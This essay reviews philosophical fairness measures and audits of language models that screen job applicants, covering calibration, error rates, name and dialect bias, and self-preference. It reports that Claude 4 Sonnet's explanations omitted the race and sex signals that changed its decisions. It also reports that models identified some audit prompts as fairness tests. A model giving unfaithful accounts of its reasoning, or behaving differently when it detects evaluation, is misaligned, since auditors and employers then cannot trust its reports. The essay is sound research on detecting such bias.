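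A change that leaves accuracy the same can only shift the budget between the two sides, and in tests on standard data sets, attempts to make models fairer largely did just that. A more accurate model has a smaller budget, which is a good reason to improve models before arguing about how to divide their errors. But accuracy here means how well the model predicts the label, and the hiring company's more accurate model rejected every able B.

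### Hedden's people, coins and rooms

If every measure were a requirement of fairness, almost every imperfect model would be unfair. Hedden avoids this conclusion by arguing that, of the measures he considers, only calibration might be a requirement. He describes a perfectly fair algorithm and checks which measures it violates, since those can't be requirements of fairness.

Each person in his example receives a random coin and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The coins are bent to different degrees, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The algorithm uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It does not use information about which room people are in, and no other method could be expected to predict better.

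In his numerical case, the coins land exactly as often as their labels imply:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The base rate is the same in both rooms but other measures differ, so unequal base rates are not the only cause of such differences. The algorithm makes more mistakes in Room B because the coins there are harder to call. Yet it seems absurd to call the algorithm unfair to the people in Room B. Its scores are still calibrated, since a score of *x* means a chance of *x* in either room.

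The example is strong evidence that unequal error rates don't by themselves *constitute* unfairness. It gives less support to calibration as a requirement of fairness, because calibration is just the measure the algorithm could not violate. Hedden argues for calibration on the grounds that a miscalibrated score's value as evidence would depend on a person's group, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. He adds that calibration is probably not enough for fairness. The model that rejected all the able Bs shows why, because it was perfectly calibrated to the supervisors' ratings.

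Calibration can require a model to use group membership. Hedden imagines that the coins have no labels, but that all the coins in Room A land heads 10% of the time and all the coins in Room B 30%. The only calibrated scores are then 0.1 for everyone in Room A and 0.3 for everyone in Room B. If fairness requires calibration but also forbids judging people by their room, no algorithm can be fair. Hedden would rather give up the ban. If the groups were races instead of rooms, that would mean openly favouring one race to satisfy a measure of fairness, and many people would give up calibration first.

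### Whether people are like coins

Critics have disputed both halves of the argument. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she wrote with Eleonora Viganò and others. They argue that the label on a coin is a fact about that person's own coin, whereas a real model scores people by how *other* people like them turned out. A measure that doesn't matter when everyone's own chance is known may therefore matter when a model has to estimate that chance from a group.

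David Gray Grant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, explains that this can be unfair because disadvantaged people tend to have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, such as an address in a prosperous district. A poor person who would certainly repay a loan therefore has more trouble showing it than an equally reliable rich person. Nobody in Hedden's rooms has this problem, because the coins provide all the evidence there is. Hedden can answer that the unfairness lies in the society that distributed the evidence unequally, not in the algorithm. This is a reasonable distinction, but it does not help the bank decide whether to use the algorithm.

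The other argument is that fairness does not require calibration either. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu 2024, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025) argues against the claim that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. People belong to many groups at once, and a score can be calibrated for some of those groups and not for others. In Hu's example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 to equal numbers of eight kinds of people. The table shows the share of each kind who go on to have the outcome.

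| | Aged 20 | Aged 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 100% | 80% |
| Black women | 60% | 80% |
| White men | 90% | 100% |
| White women | 70% | 60% |

The average is 80% for Black people, for white people and for each age, so the scores are calibrated by race and by age. But the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Her chance is 80% if we think of her as white, 67.5% if we think of her as a woman and 70% if we use everything in the table. Philosophers call the question of which group to use the *reference class problem*, and they have not agreed on a solution. Calibrating scores for more groups helps, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated for all of them, because we can always define a group as the people the model gets wrong.

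A defender of calibration could make the more modest claim that scores should be calibrated for groups such as races and sexes because those are the groups people have reason to worry about. That seems sensible, but the choice of groups then depends on a judgment about which traits matter morally, which isn't part of the formula.

*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* compares algorithms with ordinary hiring, where we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias. An interviewer might know local universities better than foreign ones, so that 80% of the local graduates she calls promising do well, but only 70% of the foreign ones do. She judges foreign graduates less reliably, but it would be odd to accuse her of favouring anyone on that evidence alone. If anything, she has been slightly generous to the foreign graduates.

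### Hellman's case for looking at error rates

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hellman argues that calibration and error rates are relevant to different questions. Predictive accuracy bears on what to believe about someone, while fairness usually concerns what we do, which also depends on how bad a mistake would be. She describes a doctor who thought a baby was very unlikely to have caught rabies from a bat that got into the house, but recommended treatment because untreated rabies is fatal. Similarly, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should find John liable if Bill sues him, but acquit him in a criminal trial, where convicting an innocent person is a much worse mistake than freeing a guilty one.

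Letting jurors convict Black defendants on the civil standard of proof, but requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt for white defendants, would clearly be discrimination. Hellman suggests looking for signs of such a double standard in the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. For COMPAS, the ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. It looks as if someone had decided that wrongly detaining a Black defendant matters less than wrongly detaining a white one.

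Hellman accepts that an unequal ratio can be misleading. The ratio is 1 in Easton and 0.25 in Weston, although the model applies the same cut-off to calibrated scores in both towns and so requires equally strong evidence against everyone. The ratios differ because more people in Easton are above the cut-off. She therefore calls an unequal ratio *suggestive* of unfairness but denies that it constitutes unfairness.

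It suggests that we should look at why the base rates differ. The data may be wrong, as arrest records can be. Or the data may be right, and the model may compound an injustice. In Hellman's example, a parole board would do this if it kept victims of child abuse in prison longer because they are more likely to reoffend.

This is a convincing account of why ProPublica's figures mattered. It also means that much of the suspicion comes from what we know about the groups. Hellman says that a difference in crime rates between Black and white Americans calls for more scrutiny than a difference in disease between two random groups. Babic and Johnson King, in a 2025 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, reach a similar position from the premise that fairness requires caring equally about each group. They treat an unequal ratio of errors as prima facie evidence that someone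 did not care equally.

### Measures that preserve existing bias

Error rates and calibration are both measured against the recorded outcomes, so they can't show what is wrong with those records. A program that perfectly copied the old admissions decisions at St George's medical school would make no errors for men or women when judged against those decisions, so it would pass both tests while rejecting the same women as before.

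*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, calls a fairness measure *bias preserving* if a model that reproduces its labels exactly is guaranteed to satisfy it, and *bias transforming* if not. Of the 20 measures the paper examines, 13 are bias preserving, including calibration and equal error rates. Equal selection rates are bias transforming, because a model that predicts every label correctly still selects groups at different rates if their rates of positive labels differ.

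During the pandemic in 2020, an algorithm replaced England's A-level exams. It fitted pupils' grades to their school's past results, so a brilliant pupil at a school that had done badly could get a lower grade than she deserved. Pupils from ethnic minorities were more likely to attend such schools. The algorithm worked as designed if we judge it by how well it reproduced the old distribution of grades.

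Wachter and colleagues argue that European discrimination law aims at *substantive* equality, which involves removing existing disadvantages as well as avoiding new ones. They recommend bias-transforming measures for decisions about people, and think anyone who uses a bias-preserving measure should have to justify relying on the old pattern. They also warn that if a bank gave loans to equal shares of two groups, one of which had lower salaries because of past injustice, it might lend to people who couldn't repay and drive some of them into bankruptcy. The bank could instead compare people with similar salaries, but then someone has to decide that salary is an acceptable reason for unequal treatment, and a developer could choose whichever reason makes the model look best.

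One objection to requiring equal selection rates is that it depends on a contested view of equality. Someone who thinks fairness requires only judging each applicant accurately has no reason to want equal rates. Wachter and colleagues concede that someone who sees nothing wrong with existing inequality can also reject their worry about preserving it. They rely instead on the aims of the law, which is a reasonable basis for advising European companies but doesn't settle the moral question.

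The same objection applies to testing a model only against past outcomes, because this assumes that those outcomes are an acceptable standard, and people can reasonably deny that too. A model can also be "bias preserving" without being unjust. One that predicted breast cancer perfectly would flag far more women than men, preserving a difference that nobody wants a hospital to remove.

### What a measured disparity proves

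American employers often use the *four-fifths rule*, which flags a selection process if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. The company that interviewed 25% of women and 40% of men has a ratio of 62.5%, so it fails. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* warns that the rule is not a legal test for discrimination, and that it will often flag the wrong practices and miss others. A company could pass it by interviewing the best 40% of the men and a random 40% of the women, which would insult the women and exclude many of the most capable women.

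A disparity is evidence of discrimination, but the strength of that evidence depends on what else could explain the gap. The company's figures would be unsurprising if far fewer of the women had a licence that the job requires. They would be much more suspicious if the women were equally qualified and the whole gap came from the penalty for career breaks. The result of a fairness test also depends on which outcome it uses. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs was well calibrated for costs but badly miscalibrated for illness, so whether its scores passed depended on what someone thought the programme was for.

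*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two systems that tell the police where to go. One predicts crime from past records, and the other uses cameras to detect offences as they happen. Both have unequal error rates across racial groups, but the predictive system seems more objectionable. The paper proposes asking whether the evidence would still be evidence in a world without the background injustice. A recording of an offence would be, but an arrest record that reflects decades of unequal policing might not be. The test is open to doubt because it is hard to say what such a world would be like, but it explains why people can judge two systems differently even when the statistics are identical.

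*A Review of Fairness* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the international standards bodies describe fair treatment as treatment "not determined by favoritism or unjust discrimination". This definition does not specify which discrimination is unjust, and without knowing that, no error rate can show that the definition is met.

Which group a difference in error rates favours can depend on how the predictions are used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical case in which officials use COMPAS to decide which prisoners get helpful services instead of which ones stay in prison. The false positive rate would still be higher for Black prisoners than for white ones, but each false positive would now be someone who received help without needing it.

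## Language models that assess and choose between people

An employer can now paste applicants' résumés into a general chatbot and ask whom to interview, without needing a model built for that purpose. The chatbot runs on a *language model*, which developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what words come next.

Using a language model changes almost every step between past cases and a decision. Nobody at the company chooses a label, because the model was not built to predict job performance or anything else about applicants. The past cases are web pages and other writing from many sources, which the employer can't check as he could his own records. Developers then train the model further, partly to remove prejudice. In *training with human feedback*, people rate the model's answers and developers adjust it to give answers like those rated highly. Finally, the user sets the task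 by writing a *prompt* in ordinary words.

The prompt also serves as the cut-off for which candidates are accepted. In some of their tests, Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told models to accept only candidates in the top 10%. The models saw one résumé at a time, so they couldn't compare candidates to identify the top 10%. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.

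Error rates and calibration are hard to measure here, since nobody knows which applicants in a set of anonymous résumés would have done the job well. But researchers can give a language model the same application repeatedly, changing one detail each time.

### Changing only the name

Economists developed this *paired test* to study human employers. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. The résumés with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

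This is the but-for test from earlier, and it captures the explanatory sense of "because of a trait". It works better on a language model than on a person because everything else in the application actually stays the same. It can't reveal motives or detect indirect discrimination. A model that marked people down for career gaps would treat Nadia exactly like a man with the same gap, so it would pass the test even if it rejected far more women than men.

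Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that, besides race and sex, a name signals education, income and citizenship, and that "Mrs." reveals that a woman is married. If a model marks down a name that it associates with poverty, the test will show a racial gap even though the model may be responding to class. On Lily Hu's view of race, the distinction between race and class may not matter much here, because being treated as poor can be part of what it is to be Black in a particular society.

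Keita and colleagues also checked whether models could identify the applicant's group from a full application, which included clues such as memberships. Four models identified the Black versions as Black almost every time, but identified the White versions as White in only 8% of answers. In most of the rest, they answered that they could not tell. A gap between Black and White applicants may therefore be a gap between applicants whose race the model identified and applicants whose race it did not.

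### Hiring audits in 2025 and 2026

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real American job advertisements. The applicants in each pair differed only in their names, and the model had to say whether to call each one. The researchers also compared how 13 of the models treated men and women. The table gives some of the gaps in percentage points, with a plus sign where the model favoured White or male applicants.

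| Model | White over Black | Men over women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that clearly favoured White or male applicants. All the others, which came out in 2024 or later, either favoured Black and female applicants or, like GPT-5.4 mini, showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues think later training first pushed models past equal treatment, so that they favoured Black and female applicants, and then brought them closer to it. The models' release dates fit this explanation, but the study did not test the effect of training.

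Each gap is an average, so decisions that favour White applicants and decisions that favour Black applicants cancel out. GPT-3.5 Turbo called only the White applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12%. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, but most of these cancelled out and left a gap of 3 points in favour of Black applicants. The pairs that cancelled are not good evidence of racial discrimination, because swapping one White name for another might have changed the answer too.

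#### What happens when the prompt is realistic

Karvonen and Marks first gave models short prompts that told them not to discriminate. As earlier researchers had found, the models treated Black and White applicants, and men and women, almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Interview rates now differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points, even though the prompts still told the models not to discriminate. Every gap favoured Black over White applicants or women over men.

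Gaps of similar size remained after the researchers removed phrases praising diversity from the Meta careers page. Those phrases had been one possible explanation for the gaps.

They also asked some models to explain their reasoning before deciding. They looked closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the sign of race or sex changed. None of the explanations mentioned race or sex, so an employer reading them would have had no reason to suspect bias.

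The researchers then changed the long lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. Using a separate set of artificial examples, they compared the average numbers for Black and White people to find the direction in which the two averages differed. While a model was judging résumés, they moved its numbers to the midpoint along that direction. They did the same for sex. The gaps shrank to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1.

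The same change also worked on résumés without names, where the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college, such as Howard, or from a mostly white university, such as Georgetown. The models favoured applicants from historically Black colleges until the researchers made the change.

Whether this is direct discrimination depends on whether the models represented race itself. A direction found using explicit signs of race also controlled how the models responded to colleges, so they seem to have represented something common to both and used it in their decisions. This may not be exactly race, since the direction could also pick up class or other things correlated with race. But it is evidence that a model can come close to direct discrimination without being given anyone's race.

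#### The newest models

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, asking the models to rate applications, accept or reject them, or rank four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the racial gap was 0.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

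The order in which the researchers listed applicants affected their ranking at least as much as race did. Applicants listed first gained about a tenth of a place. An applicant who loses a job because of this order loses it by chance rather than because of a trait.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the newer models would treat groups equally in actual use. The prompts were short, and Karvonen and Marks had found little bias in older models when prompts were short. The study also used only 12 basic applications in each field. When the applications in a list were identical except for the names, the models always ranked them equal and, if asked the purpose of the request, usually said it was a test of fairness. They also ranked applications equal when these differed only in a detail such as a hobby, so the ties may be a response to identical text rather than an attempt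 to look fair. The researchers therefore relied on lists in which the applications also differed in quality. The models seldom described these lists as tests unless the question suggested it.

#### Pay instead of interviews

Keita and colleagues found a gap in the other direction when they asked about pay. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six ethnic groups, and asked five older or smaller models to estimate a salary. On average, every model estimated 1% to 3% more for the male versions. GPT-4o mini, acting as a recruiter, estimated $899 more for men.

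However, the male and female versions differed in more than the name and pronouns. The male versions described the person with words like "decisive", and the female versions used words like "empathetic". In a smaller test with 300 résumés, the researchers gave both versions the same description. A male name, title and pronouns then raised the estimate in some cases but not others. Where the effect was clear, the name, title and pronouns explained between a third and three-fifths of the original gap.

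### When the model favours women and minorities

If GPT-3.5 Turbo discriminated against Black applicants, it seems natural to say that the models with the opposite gap discriminated against White applicants. Gao and colleagues take this view, writing that a screening tool that favours either group "fails the basic requirement of equal treatment".

Someone who thinks only disadvantaged groups can be victims of discrimination could reply that a gap against Black applicants adds to the disadvantages they face from human employers, while a gap in their favour may offset some of them. This is a good reason to think a gap against Black applicants is worse, but a weaker reason to deny that a gap in their favour discriminates against a White applicant who loses an interview because of it.

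The usual defence of positive discrimination also fits these models badly. An employer who favours women to correct an imbalance can say what the aim is, how long the policy will last and why it justifies the disadvantage to men. Nobody in the audits had adopted such an aim. Karvonen and Marks even forbade it in their prompts, and the size of the advantage depended on details such as whether the prompt described the company. A supporter of affirmative action can therefore object to these gaps without adopting a symmetrical definition of discrimination.

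### Prejudice that direct questions miss

Developers can try to remove racial prejudice from a model by finding answers that insult Black people and training the model not to give them. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether any prejudice remained. They gave 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English and in standard American English. Some were pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy", and others differed in meaning. The prompts asked what the writer was like and never mentioned race.

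When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, it gave only positive descriptions, such as "brilliant". But it associated people who wrote in African American English with words like "lazy". The researchers also compared GPT-3.5 with an earlier version that had not been trained with human feedback. They found that this training had improved the direct answers but left the associations with dialect about as negative. They point out that common data sets for this training contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

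African American English also affected the models' decisions. They matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

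*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) found the same contrast in 19 later models, including GPT-5. The models were about 3 percentage points more likely to call someone hireable if the person had a Black name, but about 31 points less likely if the person wrote in African American English. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the biases that auditors could easily check for, such as a lower score for Lakisha than for Emily. An audit that changed only names would have missed the larger effect of dialect.

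Language models can show more bias when they compare people directly. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets in different dialects for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap between the dialects was generally larger when the models saw both tweets together, as they might when ranking applicants. For two of the models, it grew further when the prompt named the dialects. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, likewise found that calling someone a dialect speaker produced more bias than showing a text in dialect. Naming a group therefore doesn't always reduce a model's visible bias. It may do so mainly for groups that developers had in mind.

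Standard English is relevant to some jobs. A newspaper hiring a copy editor can reasonably count mistakes in an application against the applicant. But how a cook writes to friends has little to do with cooking, and using a dialect is not evidence that someone committed murder. Hofmann and colleagues also tested other dialects and texts with random errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard English could not adequately explain the results. In the cook's case, the models' response therefore looks like discrimination by proxy, although nobody chose dialect as a stand-in for race.

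### A preference for machine-written text

Language models may also favour people who use language models. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked several models to choose between two products, scientific papers or films. Both descriptions were of the same item, but a person had written one and a model had written the other. The researchers presented each pair in both orders. They also asked 13 human assistants to choose without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often the models and the assistants chose the description by GPT-4.

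| Choice between | Human judges | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

Laurito and colleagues counted the models' preference as bias only where it exceeded people's, because a text that people also prefer may simply be better. This is sensible, but only six people judged each kind of item, and they could say they had no preference, which may make their percentages hard to compare with the models'. For films, the difference between models and people disappeared when GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions.

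*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) studied recruitment using 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widespread. It reports that models' preference for their own writing can distort how they evaluate candidates. Two equally qualified applicants could then fare differently because only one used the same model as the employer.

Laurito and colleagues call the preference potential discrimination against humans "as a class". They use "discrimination" narrowly, to mean a consequential pattern of choices that correlates with the candidates' identity but with nothing else relevant to the choice. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objects that the models were never told who had written anything, and may have responded to style or to real differences in quality. In their *Reply to Yu et al* (2025),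 Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues accept that style may explain the results, but answer that treating style as evidence of a better product is still a mistake, and that people who write their own text lose out either way.

The reply shows that the preference can be harmful and unjustified, but not that it is directed at humans. A human seller who asks a chatbot to write the description gets the advantage, so the trait that counts against people is having written their own text. This is enough for discrimination on the unrestricted view, but probably not on the social salience view, at least until such models make choices in many areas of life.

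The preference for model-written text could also be indirect discrimination against older or poorer applicants, if they use language models less. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", the price of a model good enough to get past other models. A company would have trouble justifying the preference for a job that involves no writing. The experiment did not measure who uses these tools, so it doesn't show whether older or poorer applicants are affected more.

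### Biased statements and biased decisions

Language models also show social bias in statements that don't decide whether anyone gets a job or a loan. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models without further training, and some with it, tended to praise the speaker's group and disparage others. Hofmann and colleagues call the harm of portraying a group badly *representational*, and distinguish it from *allocational* harm, which is giving a group less of something.

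Under the generic definition, a biased statement discriminates against someone only if it puts them at a disadvantage. This is most obvious when somebody acts on the statement. Suppose a model writes that Emily is "supportive" and Ryan is "decisive", and a manager who reads only these summaries makes Ryan the team leader. The model made no decision, but its description may be why Emily was not chosen. In the study by Keita and colleagues, models described the female versions of the résumés as warmer and less forceful. They were mostly repeating gendered words already in the résumés, so the study is not strong evidence that a name alone has this effect.

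A statement might also wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. If a company's chatbot tells an applicant that people who talk like her are stupid, she has a complaint under the accounts based on disrespect or social meaning, even if she gets the job. Her complaint is against the company, because it chose to let the chatbot speak for it. If a researcher gets the same sentence from a model in a laboratory and deletes it, the sentence is just as biased, but it is hard to find anyone it wrongs.

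A model's statements are also poor evidence of how it makes decisions. The explanations that Karvonen and Marks read didn't mention race, but race affected the decisions. Törnberg found the opposite mismatch, in which models tended to rate people with Black names as less self-disciplined but rated them as more hireable.

The second rating can cause harm even if it doesn't affect the hiring scores. Companies and researchers also use language models to label large collections of text, and those labels can become data for other models. If an employer later trains a screening tool on records that include a rating for self-discipline, the tool uses that rating to help decide who gets an interview.
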